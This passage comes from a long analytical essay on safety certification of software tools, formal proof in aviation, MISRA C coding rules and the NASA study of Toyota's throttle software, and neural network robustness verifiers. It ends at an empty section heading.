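A code generator for Level A software meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. Cofer described qualification at the strictest levels as still difficult, and thought a qualified generator brought little benefit. The developer can instead leave the generator unqualified and use a second tool to check the generated code against the original model. This verifier can miss errors but cannot introduce them, so TQL-5 is enough.

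In a car, the generator has an impact of TI2, but ordinary testing of the generated code may well reveal its mistakes. Assuming a typical development process, Lawford put one such generator at TCL1 and a tool that analyses how component failures lead to hazards at TCL3. In aviation he reversed the order, with the generator at TQL-1, the strictest level, and the hazard analysis tool at TQL-5, the least strict. He called these classifications preliminary, but if they are right, the work needed to use a tool as evidence depends partly on which industry's scheme applies, even when the tool checks the same thing.

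### The question neither scheme settles

Both schemes focus on whether a tool's error could go unnoticed, and neither requires anyone to show that the property the tool checks is important for safety. DO-330 comes closest by requiring the user to review whether the tool's stated requirements are complete and relevant, but Pothon explains that this means relevant to the credit claimed. For a program that checks source code against a coding standard, the credit is for the objective "Source code conforms to standards", so the review does not have to consider whether that standard prevents accidents.

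A correct tool can report full coverage even when much of the running program remains untested. Bagnara shows a short C function that a single test covers completely. A compiler optimising for speed turns it into much longer machine code with extra branches, which the same test does not fully cover. According to Bagnara, unit tests that achieve full MC/DC on the source cover only 50% to 80% of the machine code. An analyser that measures only source coverage could qualify without revealing the gap in machine-code coverage.

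DO-178C sets the objectives, 71 of them for Level A by Cofer's count, and a separate safety assessment of the aircraft identifies the hazards. This division is sensible because someone who qualifies a coverage analyser should not have to revisit both. But it limits how far qualification can explain which properties developers demonstrate. A tool that looks for a danger outside the objectives needs no qualification, and a developer earns no software certification credit for using it. The objectives therefore do more than qualification to determine which properties earn credit, while qualification affects how much effort it takes to demonstrate them.

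### Kits, certificates and who pays

Vendors reduce the effort of qualifying a tool by supplying qualification kits. Bagnara, who is also chief technology officer of the tool vendor BUGSENG, says a kit should contain document templates, a safety manual for the tool, and a test suite that customers can inspect, rerun and extend. The suite needs thousands of tests for a program that checks C code against the MISRA rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. He estimates that a good kit reduces qualification effort by a factor of ten to a hundred.

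The customer still has to run the tests with its own settings. C99 leaves 112 details of the C language for each compiler to define, so the same source code can behave differently depending on the compiler. Changing a single option can make a checking tool analyse a different program from the one that will run in the car.

Some vendors advertise tools as certified, which Bagnara calls a "marketing hoax", and he blames certain certification agencies for supporting the practice. One of his examples is a promise that a tool can reach TCL1. That level depends on how well the customer's process would catch the tool's errors, which the vendor cannot know. The customer remains responsible for choosing and qualifying the tool, even if it comes with a certificate.

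A vendor can recover the cost of developing a kit from many buyers, but not when a specialised tool has only one industrial customer. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, gives the example of Alt-Ergo, a program that proves logical formulas automatically. Airbus wanted to use it in checking C code for the A350. Inria, a French research institute, prepared a package with a 65-page description of the qualified parts and about 600 tests, and disabled every feature the package didn't cover. This took two to three person-months and would have to be repeated for each new version. It also led the developers to review all of the code and improve some of it.

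Suppose a small project needs 200 days of work with testing or 180 with proof, not counting tool qualification. A kit reduces qualification of the testing tools to ten days, but the proof tool has no kit and takes 50. The totals are 210 days for testing and 230 for proof, so the team chooses testing even though proof itself takes less work. If a kit also cut the proof tool's qualification to ten days, proof would take 20 fewer days than testing in total. On a project ten times as large, proof would take less time even without a kit, at 1,850 days compared with 2,010. A missing kit therefore matters most to small companies and to teams trying a method for the first time.

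Car makers can also avoid qualifying some tools by changing their development process. Slotosch and colleagues examined an industrial chain of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools needed qualification. After the team added some low-effort checks, such as inspecting a log of every compiler call, only one did. They estimate that the analysis and the remaining qualification took 60 days, compared with 120 days to qualify the 12 tools that a quick standard classification would have flagged.

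Those figures assume ten days per qualification, which could be far too low without a kit. They also cover only 25 of the tools, because the quick method could not classify the rest. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which develops software for this kind of analysis. The change in the process is more informative than the saving. The team added checks to avoid qualification, and those checks could catch real errors in its tools, though not new hazards in the car.

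### Does qualification hold back formal proof?

These rules may favour established testing tools over formal proof. A team usually wants proof to replace some testing, since otherwise it pays for both. At Levels A and B, using proof in place of tests raises the proof tool's qualification level from TQL-5 to TQL-4, which adds 24 objectives. Pothon notes that a team unable to meet them can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what the tool directly checks, but the team would then have to keep the tests it had hoped to drop.

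Companies with older methods also have an easier path. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows a company to keep its DO-178B processes for new projects, including its process for qualifying tools, if those processes have a good record. The company can use formal methods with these processes only if the FAA has already accepted such methods on one of the company's certified projects. The same condition applies to two other newer techniques, so it seems to reflect general caution about new techniques rather than a particular distrust of proof.

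However, researchers may overestimate how hard it is to qualify a proof tool. Cofer told his audience that the requirements were much less demanding than they imagined. At TQL-5, a company only has to test the tool in its own setting. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires the underlying method to be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. Peer-reviewed papers typically provide the evidence of soundness, and nobody has to prove that the tool itself is free of bugs. Lawford also thought that qualifying such a tool might not be very hard.

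Companies had rarely qualified formal tools, so NASA investigated whether this was feasible. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the project, which Rockwell Collins led from 2014 to 2016. The team simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) also identifies obstacles to qualifying existing tools and proposes ways to overcome them. No authority had to rule on the simulated application, so the exercise is better evidence that the paperwork can be done than that a company would find it worthwhile.

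They also investigated a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. Each time it proves a property, the model checker can produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a simpler program can check. The developer then qualifies only the simpler program. This could matter a great deal for the solvers inside many proof tools, which decide whether logical formulas can be true. Tinelli, who took part in the NASA project, reports that the major solvers contain 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code, compared with about 3,500 in his team's certificate checker. He also reports that users still find bugs in mature versions of the solvers, and he considers ordinary qualification infeasible for them.

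Checking certificates takes computing time, though most small examples in Tinelli's early results needed less than a second. For the largest example, a model of flight control logic, Kind 2 took 56 minutes to prove the property and another 93 to generate the certificate, and a separate solver then took almost three hours to check it. Those times would be tolerable overnight but awkward for engineers who change the design several times a day.

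### Proof in place of tests at Airbus

Airbus was using formal verification before the new rules. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) dates the company's industrial use of it from 2001. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus replaced some unit tests with what it calls unit proof on parts of the critical software for the A400M, A380 and A350. During design, an engineer writes each detailed requirement as a formal contract, which states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. After the C code is produced in a separate step, a proof tool tries to show that it fulfils the contract for every permitted input.

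DO-178B did not provide for this substitution, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. The company also had to analyse the compiled code to make sure that the compiler preserved what the engineers had proved about the source. It still tested timing, hardware and how the parts worked together. Even with this extra work, Moy and colleagues say that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs when the software changed. They give no figure for the effort saved at Airbus, and some of them work for Airbus or for companies that sell verification tools.

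Dassault Aviation's experience is weaker evidence about credit. Its engineers used proof experimentally on flight control software for Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not violate the program's internal assumptions. They had previously checked this by hand rather than by testing. Setting up the proofs took about a person-month, as much as one round of manual checking, so they saved no effort on the first release. They saved roughly a person-month on each later release.

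DO-333 gave every developer access to the route that Airbus had negotiated. A proof runs no code, so structural coverage does not apply to it, and the supplement substitutes four activities. The developer must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs. The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and a relevant input condition for every output. The developer must also show that the program's outputs do not depend on its inputs in unintended ways. Finally, reviewers look for code that serves no requirement.

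These activities can reveal a mistake that coverage would miss. In the spoiler example, tests could achieve full coverage without revealing that the code omits the right landing gear, but a proof of the code "A and B" against the requirement "A and (B or C)" would fail. If the engineers had also left the right gear out of the requirement, the proof would succeed. The requirement would also pass the completeness check, since it would still specify what the spoilers should do in every case. Moy and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods cannot find all missing requirements, and write that errors in systems already in service tend to come from requirements, not code. Credit for proof therefore gives developers more choice of method, but they still earn the credit by showing that the code agrees with the requirements.

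### What practitioners say stops them

If Airbus could obtain credit before DO-333 existed, qualification alone cannot explain why other companies hold back from using formal methods. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including the FAA, NASA and Boeing. They named 120 barriers, which *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, a poster from the same study, lists by category. Education was the largest category with 27, followed by shortcomings of the tools with 20 and the industrial environment, such as tight schedules, with 16. Certification had 11 and cost had six.

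Uncertainty about qualifying tools was one of the certification complaints. Of the 11 certification complaints counted in the poster, four were about a lack of credit for formal methods and three were about authorities' reluctance to change. That leaves at most four of the 120 responses for tool qualification, if the researchers counted it under certification, which seems likely. However, the participants spoke when DO-178C was less than two years old, and 11 of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins. The researchers had also chosen people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods, and 18 of the 31 said their organisation's use of them had grown in the previous five years. Companies that had never considered proof might have answered differently.

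Later lists are similar. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America and found scalability, skills and education among the main challenges. In May 2026, engineers at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, listed difficulty in scaling up to real systems, interfaces designed for experts, a shortage of commercially licensed and supported tools, and the skills needed for proof. Their list, in Tahat, Hardin and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, does not mention qualification. Cofer is a co-author, so the team probably did not omit it out of ignorance. But the slides present a project that uses language models to make proof easier, which gave the team a reason to emphasise the barriers it hoped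 to remove.

That project's software turns English requirements into formal contracts, writes code, and repairs both until a verifier accepts them. In a trial on an infant incubator, it produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. As with the unqualified code generator described earlier, a developer could rely on a qualified verifier to check the language model's code. A person would still have to compare each contract with the English requirement, because the verifier cannot check whether they mean the same thing. If such software makes expertise less scarce, qualification may become a larger share of the remaining cost.

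The surveys also cannot separate the barriers from one another. An engineer who lacks the training to use a proof tool never tries to qualify it, and so has no reason to complain about qualification. A shortage of commercially supported tools may partly be a qualification problem, because a tool without a vendor is unlikely to come with a qualification kit. There may be no vendor because too few engineers have the skills to use the tool, or because they are used to testing and content with it.

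Two comparisons would give firmer answers. One would track the use of proof at many companies before and after DO-333, separating those that could buy a qualified tool from those that couldn't. The other would compare aircraft projects with car projects of similar size, skill and budget, since car makers can often avoid qualification by doing extra checks. If proof spread faster in the car projects, qualification could plausibly explain the difference. The existing evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that qualification adds a real cost, especially for new tools with few customers, and that practitioners complain far more often about training and usability than about qualification.

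## Coding rules and static analysis in car software

Checking a program against a list of coding rules takes far less expertise than proving it correct. The usual list for car software is MISRA C. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a group of British motor companies, first published it in 1998 and released revised editions in 2004 and 2012. C code can compile without errors or warnings and still do something the programmer did not intend. MISRA C defines a safer subset of the language by banning or restricting constructs that experts consider risky.

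ISO 26262 recommends using a safer subset of the programming language at every Automotive Safety Integrity Level and gives MISRA C as an example, so a MISRA compliance report is convenient evidence to show an assessor. Customers also ask for this evidence. InformIT's *Coding Guidelines* attributes the renewed interest in coding rules to customers who had lost money through software faults and wanted some confidence that their suppliers had avoided the best-known faults.

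A static analysis tool does most of the checking. For each violation, it lists the file, the line and the rule. The programmer can then change the code or write a deviation record that justifies the exception. Programmers need this formal record to deviate from required rules and may never deviate from mandatory ones, but a project can set aside advisory rules altogether.

### What a checker can settle

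The writers of MISRA C label each rule decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if an algorithm can determine, for any program, whether the code complies. One example is the ban on octal constants, which this line breaks:

```c
int delay = 010;
```

C treats a number with a leading zero as octal, or base eight, so a delay written as 010 is eight, although most readers would take it for ten. A checker can find every violation without raising a false alarm just by looking for the leading zero.

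An undecidable rule forbids programmers to use a local variable before giving it a value:

```c
int pressure;
if (sensor_ready()) {
    pressure = read_sensor();
}
set_brake(pressure);
```

If brake software uses a sensor reading before one has been stored, the brake receives whatever number happened to be in memory. Whether this can occur depends on what the program does when it runs, and no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program. A rule that depends on such a question is called undecidable. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (2018) explains that a tool checking an undecidable rule needs a third answer besides yes and no, "don't know". The tool's makers must choose between reporting the doubtful cases, which produces false alarms, and ignoring them, which misses real violations.

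A programmer can silence the warning by writing "int pressure = 0" in the first line. The code then complies with the rule, but the brake receives a pressure reading of zero whenever the sensor is not ready. Someone who understands the brakes has to decide whether that is safe, and the checker does not flag the need for that decision.

*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) counts 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in MISRA C, so a tool can in principle always determine whether code complies with the other 121, or about 77%. The undecidable rules cover some of the most serious dangers. According to *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (2020), most interesting properties of programs are undecidable, including whether a program can divide by zero or write outside the memory set aside for it.

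These labels are useful evidence on whether tools shape rules. The committee included rules that tools cannot settle, making 11 of the 37 undecidable rules mandatory and another 22 required. But it wrote many rules with tools in mind. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares how MISRA C and another standard, CERT C, treat the same hazard. The CERT C guidance is to "be aware" of it, which no tool can check, while MISRA C bans the construct that causes it. A ban is easy to enforce, but it also catches harmless uses of the construct.

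### Do violations point to faults?

If the banned constructs cause faults, violations should be common on the lines where programmers later find faults. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested this on a driver from the chip maker NXP that lets a phone receive television. The driver, about 91,000 lines of C, suited the study because its developers had not used a coding standard, so they had not already removed violations. Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA checker on 214 versions and tracked each violation across them, counting it as a hit if programmers eventually changed or deleted its line while fixing a recorded fault.

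Fixes touched 17% of the lines, so picking lines at random would have found one touched by a fix 17% of the time. The code violated 72 of the 141 rules then in force. Boogerd and Moonen sorted these 72 rules into three groups, according to whether violations and faults rose and fell together over time. In each group, only 3% to 7% of violations were on lines that fixes touched. By their test, nine individual rules did significantly better than chance, with 24% to 50% of their violations on such lines, while 29 rules had no violations on them.

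Even the count of nine rules may be too high. Four of those rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit, and two lines picked at random would include at least one hit 31% of the time. The rule about variables without a value had 15 violations and about four hits. That rate is higher than the 17% expected from random lines, but the difference could easily be luck.

Boogerd and Moonen repeated the study on a larger and more mature NXP television component. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009) reports that 10 of 88 rules predicted the location of faults and that about half had no hits. One rule, evidently the ban on comments that begin with two slashes, produced 83% of all violations. By the researchers' count, only the rule requiring programmers to declare a function before calling it predicted faults in both projects. Their revised figures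 for the phone software would add a second rule, against mixing the "++" operator with other operators in one expression.

Boogerd and Moonen warn that enforcing the whole standard could make software less reliable, because every change may introduce a new fault. They cite a study by Adams that put this risk at 15% per correction. If a team rewrites 100 lines that break a rule, and four of them contain real faults, it removes at most four faults and, at Adams's rate, adds 15. For 61 of the 72 rules in the phone software, fewer than 15% of the violating lines contained real faults.

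The calculation probably overstates the danger. Adding a pair of brackets is less risky than repairing a complicated fault, as Boogerd and Moonen partly concede. The warning also concerns existing code, and a programmer who follows the rules from the start has no violations to rewrite. The studies could not measure the faults that following the rules would have prevented, and neither product was safety-critical.

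The television team was already selective. Its software architect suspected that breaking the rules on converting between types of number was more harmful than breaking the others. Three of these conversion rules were among the ten good predictors, and the developers were correcting violations of them for the next release. Boogerd and Moonen similarly recommend starting with a few rules that suit the product and adding others as evidence accumulates. *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009) extended their method to three industrial projects to help teams choose rules and rank violations. A supplier whose contract demands full compliance has less freedom to choose rules this way, because it must justify each departure from a required rule even if its own records link that rule to no faults.

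Les Hatton, a software researcher who helped popularise the idea of safer language subsets, was harsher. He compared how often typical code breaks the rules with how often it contains faults, and concluded that both the 1998 and 2004 editions were "too noisy to be of any real use". He thought programmers faced with so many warnings would overlook the few that mattered.

Bagnara and his colleagues defend MISRA C on different grounds, arguing that its purpose is to prevent hazards and make code easier to review, not to predict where bugs are. A rule can do this even if most violations are harmless, just as a ban on trailing cables in a workshop makes sense although few cables ever trip anyone. Bagnara's company sells a MISRA checker, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. The argument is still a fair objection to the NXP studies, which did not measure how long reviewers took or what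 they overlooked. But it also makes the benefit of compliance much harder to test, and counting violations does not measure that benefit.

### How a vendor chooses what to report

Many developers use static analysis to find bugs, whether or not a rule requires it. Coverity began as a university research tool and went on sale in 2002. Its developers describe in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* how commercial pressure changed it. To make a sale, a salesperson and an engineer would visit a company, run the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code, and present the results soon afterwards. The engineer had to explain each report on the spot to programmers who tended to dismiss anything they didn't understand as a false alarm.

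Coverity therefore dropped some kinds of analysis. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but many users could not follow the explanations. Coverity later restored the checks. Its developers also found that users began to ignore the tool if more than about 30% of its reports were false alarms, so they aimed for less than 20%, usually by accepting that the tool would miss some bugs.

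Customers did not always welcome a better tool. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed half of them. When the company upgraded to version 3.6, the tool found 3,600, and the manager was furious because the new total seemed to undo the team's work. Some customers never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before a release, most often when they used the tool to decide whether the release was ready. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per version, which ruled out whole classes of analysis.

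This is one company's account of itself, but it gives unflattering reasons for what the company did. It shows that a tool's makers can influence developers by what they leave out, since customers could not decide whether to act on concurrency reports they never saw. Managers wanted a falling graph and programmers wanted reports they could understand, and no regulator was involved.

Customers also had a sensible reason to leave some errors alone. Those with more than about 1,000 reports typically fixed only new ones, since changing code that nobody had touched for years might break it. Boogerd and Moonen's warning is based on the same concern.

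### The Toyota investigation

In 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry left a freeway in Oklahoma, sped down the exit ramp and crashed. The 76-year-old driver was badly hurt and her passenger died. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle-control software. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The car had no black box that could have settled the matter. In October 2013 a jury found Toyota liable, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages, but the technical dispute continued.

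By then NASA had already studied the software at the request of the US road safety regulator. Its engineers spent about four months in 2010 examining the more than 280,000 lines of engine code in the 2005 Camry. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes how they combined static analysis with model checking, simulations and vehicle tests. The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, gives the detailed results.

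Coverity issued 418 warnings, while those listed for CodeSonar, a slower tool that analyses code more deeply, add up to 4,220. CodeSonar reported 962 places where the program might write past the end of a memory area, compared with 39 in Coverity's nearest category. NASA's engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration. They noted that the warnings from leading tools overlap remarkably little and recommended using several tools. Toyota mainly used a different tool, QAC, so by NASA's reasoning Toyota would have seen a different set of problems.

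The engineers also checked the code against only 35 of the MISRA C rules. They chose those rules because an existing NASA tool could verify them, and most concerned macros, which are abbreviations that C expands before compiling the program. The tool thus determined which properties the engineers examined in this part of an investigation meant to find the cause of a danger. This probably did little harm, since the rule check was a small part of the work.

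NASA found that the code broke 14 of the 35 rules, 7,134 times in all. Philip Koopman, a software safety expert testifying for the plaintiffs, told the jury that every 30 violations meant, on average, three minor bugs and one major one, according to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013). At that rate, the code would have about 238 major bugs.

However, three rules about macros accounted for almost 99% of the violations. In the two NXP projects, more than a thousand violations of the same three rules produced only about ten hits. The NXP results therefore give little reason to trust Koopman's ratio for this mixture of violations, though it may hold as an average over many programs and the full set of rules.

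One MISRA rule that seems relevant forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each call uses more of a memory area called the stack, and if the stack overflows, the program may corrupt other data. Toyota used a tool that estimated the maximum stack size at 1,688 bytes. The Camry code contained recursion in three places, and the tool could not analyse recursive programs, according to its manual. Toyota knew of this limitation and set aside 4,096 bytes, more than twice the estimate.

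A MISRA checker could have flagged the recursion, but NASA's 35 rules evidently did not include the ban on recursion, since it is not in the list of violations. NASA's engineers found the recursion while analysing the program's timing. In NXP's television component, 18 violations of the same rule had produced no hits. A rule that is unhelpful in a television can still deserve attention in a throttle controller with very little memory. NASA established no link between the recursion and unintended acceleration.

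Toyota told NASA that it used recursion so that engineers could reuse existing code without changing it, which avoided additional testing. But neither the stack tool nor NASA's timing tool could analyse the resulting code automatically. The effort needed to produce evidence therefore influenced the software itself, although there is no sign that Toyota was trying to evade a check.

### Faults that coding rules would not reveal

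The Camry's engine software consisted of many tasks that took turns on one processor and shared many variables. Suppose one task reads a counter, adds one and writes the result back. If a more urgent task interrupts and changes the counter between the read and the write, the first task will overwrite that change. Toyota's coding standard required programmers to block interruptions at such moments, but NASA found places where they had not done so.

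NASA counted 9,273 variables in Toyota's software that every task could access, 82% of the total. Its checks for safer coding also flagged thousands of variables that programmers could have made less accessible. Those warnings identify a risky style but do not show whether any particular access is unsafe. That depends on which tasks use the variable, how urgent they are and when they can interrupt each other. NASA suggested that Toyota reduce the number of shared variables or develop a specialised tool to check them.

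The plaintiffs' experts also alleged a design fault in the fail-safes, which were meant to close the throttle or limit the engine if something went wrong. Safety Research & Strategies recounts testimony that a single failure could disable many of them just as the driver lost control of the throttle. Every line of such a program could comply with MISRA C. To find the problem, an engineer has to trace what each fail-safe depends on and work out what else would stop working if that failed.

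Michael Barr, another of the plaintiffs' experts, spent about 15 months on the code. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he wrote that his team had found what NASA had looked for, a software malfunction that opens the throttle and that no fail-safe reliably detects. NASA had considered such a malfunction as a hypothetical cause but found no path in the code that would trigger it.

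These conclusions are less contradictory than they look. NASA said only that, "with the tools utilized", it had found no software defect that could by itself cause unintended acceleration, and Barr had more time. But showing that a malfunction could happen does not prove that it happened in Oklahoma. NASA found no Toyota that repeatedly accelerated on its own with a wide-open throttle. It also accepted that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, and said nobody could reliably estimate how often.

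There is also no good evidence that rule checkers distracted Toyota from these design questions. ISO 26262 did not exist when Toyota developed the 2005 Camry, and the company's coding standard was older than MISRA C, although Toyota's engineers estimated that they followed about half of the MISRA rules. Most of Toyota's own standard concerned naming and style. Programmers generally obeyed its rules on tabs and line length, but at least 105 of 343 "switch" statements, which choose between several cases, broke the rule requiring them to cover unexpected values. Programmers also followed a rule against function calls inside conditions, which was intended to prevent unwanted side effects, and frequently ignored a limit on the length of names, so they did not consistently favor trivial rules.

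Toyota also told NASA that its engineers had inspected the shared variables by hand, using a tool-generated list, and had documented the results. NASA estimated that a thorough inspection could take 17 to 34 weeks. NASA's engineers had time to check only a small random sample and found no discrepancies in it.

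## Neural network verifiers and local robustness

Coding rules apply to code that people write. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. A rule checker can examine the program that multiplies and adds these numbers, but it cannot tell whether the network will recognise a stop sign. Verifiers analyse the weights themselves, and researchers mostly use them to prove local robustness. According to the usual definition, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, set out, a network f is locally robust at an input x if

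for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here x′ is any altered version of the input, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance from the original that the person writing the property allows. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel in a picture may change by up to ε at the same time.

### A proof by intervals

Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

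h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network then computes a margin, m = h1 + h2 − 0.5, and its answer stays the same as long as m is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0.2 and the margin is 0.5.

If ε is 0.1, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. Their sum is at least 0.6 and x1 − x2 is at least 0, so h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at least 0. The margin is then at least 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a few additions and subtractions prove robustness for infinitely many inputs.

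If ε is 0.2, x1 can fall to 0.3, and x2 can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Then h1 is at least 0.4 and h2 is at least 0, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1 and the proof fails. Yet no permitted input makes the margin negative. The interval method combined the worst value of h1 with the worst value of h2, although no single input produces both. The value of h1 falls to 0.4 only at (0.3, 0.1), where h2 is 0.2.

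A verifier can still prove robustness by considering two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the margin is 2·x1 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h2 is 0 and both inputs are at least 0.3, so the margin is again at least 0.1. At an ε of 0.3, no method can prove robustness, because the permitted input (0.2, 0.1) gives a margin of −0.1.

| ε | Interval bound on m | True minimum of m | Interval method | With case splitting |
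|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | proved | proved |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | unknown | proved |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | unknown | refuted |

The plain interval method is an incomplete verifier, since it sometimes fails to prove a property that is true. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time, but every ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the hardest questions can take impractically long. The best tools in VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers, combine fast bounds with case splitting and run on graphics processors, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

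An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property, but it can still be sound, as the aviation supplement on formal methods requires, if it never declares a false property true. SobolBox, one of the tools in the contest, is not sound because it samples many inputs instead of covering them all. Its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound". In the main 2025 results, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 55 answers from SobolBox that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

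Tools that are sound in theory can also contain mistakes. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested five leading verifiers on networks they had already proved robust mathematically. They found a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular tools. Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, although computers round every result. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found inputs that violated a supposedly proven property because of rounding. In the 2025 contest, some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. An assessor who accepts a proof as evidence therefore needs to know which arithmetic it covers.

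### What the proof leaves open

The definition requires the network's answers to be consistent but not correct, so a network that calls every sign a stop sign is perfectly robust. Researchers usually avoid this by starting from a picture that the network classifies correctly. A person still supplies the correct label for that one picture, and the proof extends it to every picture nearby. If the person mislabelled a worn "80" sign as "30", a successful proof shows that the network makes the same mistake on every nearby picture.

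A proof also covers only inputs close to the chosen one, so proofs about German signs could not reveal the errors on Chinese signs.

Pixel distance also does not match what people notice. If the sun comes out and every pixel value rises by 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the new picture falls outside the region for an ε of 15, though a driver would read the sign as easily as before. MetaRoom, one set of contest questions, is meant to deal with this by testing whether an indoor robot still recognises objects when its camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a movement of 0.00001 metres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Real cameras do move and rotate, but this distance is less than the width of a human hair.

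### Why researchers settled on this property

Local robustness became popular partly because of a real failure. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest to a paper by Szegedy and others, which showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could alter the output of even a very accurate network. The same kind of error might make a car overlook a pedestrian, so researchers had a reason to prevent it that did not depend on verifiers.

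The lack of alternatives to local robustness also mattered. Alberti and colleagues, like Albarghouthi, point out that specifying the right answer for every picture or text is often impractical or impossible. But they think the field concentrates too heavily on local robustness, and they want languages for specifying a wider range of properties.

Cordeiro and colleagues add a more principled reason. Ideally, a specification would cover the inputs a network will receive in operation, a set they call the data manifold. For a road-sign classifier, that would be every picture its camera might take within the operational design domain. Usually nobody can describe this set mathematically, so researchers approximate it with small regions around known examples. Local robustness is a substitute for the property they would prefer to prove. How good a substitute it is depends on the choice of examples,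 which a verifier does not check.

The order of events also counts against the idea that limited tools pushed researchers toward robustness from the beginning. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, neural network verification started with controllers for autonomous systems, whose designers could state what the controller should do. Researchers turned to robustness later, when they extended the methods to properties that depend on data. It seems at least as likely that they chose robustness because machine learning had moved into image recognition and the property suited images.

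### A format made for robustness

Tools can still influence what happens after such a choice. Contest entrants write their questions in a common format, VNN-LIB, which Alberti and colleagues say was originally designed with local robustness in mind. Version 1.0 lets entrants limit one network's inputs and compare its outputs, using only linear arithmetic. It cannot refer to two networks at once, to the values inside a network, or to a collection of pictures, so a property has to be restated for each picture. Cordeiro and colleagues found that their one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for a small picture.

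People who wanted to ask other questions had to work around these limits, and some also simplified their networks to suit the verifiers. The 2025 contest report includes these examples.

| Question set | Purpose of the network | What the proposers changed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | Passed the inputs through to the output and added a linear layer | VNN-LIB could not express a limit that depends on the inputs |
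| ml4acopf | Predicting power flows in a grid | Built the equations for the grid's limits into the network | VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines |
| NN4Sys | Finding records in a database | Trained one large network to replace a tree of smaller ones | Verifiers could not conveniently handle the tree |
| ViT | Classifying pictures | Used few layers and replaced one type of normalisation with another | Transformers, the type of network used, are hard to verify |

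The changes to LinearizeNN and ml4acopf added a calculation to the original prediction without altering it, so a proof still applies to the controller or the power model. A determined researcher could therefore express an application-level property despite the format's limits. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to the related workaround of merging several networks into one file before verifying them, because the merged file is not the software that will run.

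In NN4Sys and ViT, by contrast, the proposers altered the system itself. The two ViT networks classified only about 60% and 62% of pictures correctly, too few for a product. Another set, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a small drone. Its proposers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a network trained to imitate them, which avoided functions that are awkward to verify. The resulting proof applies to that network, so somebody would have to show separately that a real drone behaves closely enough like it. These proposers were all writing contest questions, so their changes are evidence of what verifiers make convenient but not of what manufacturers do.

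### Counting the questions

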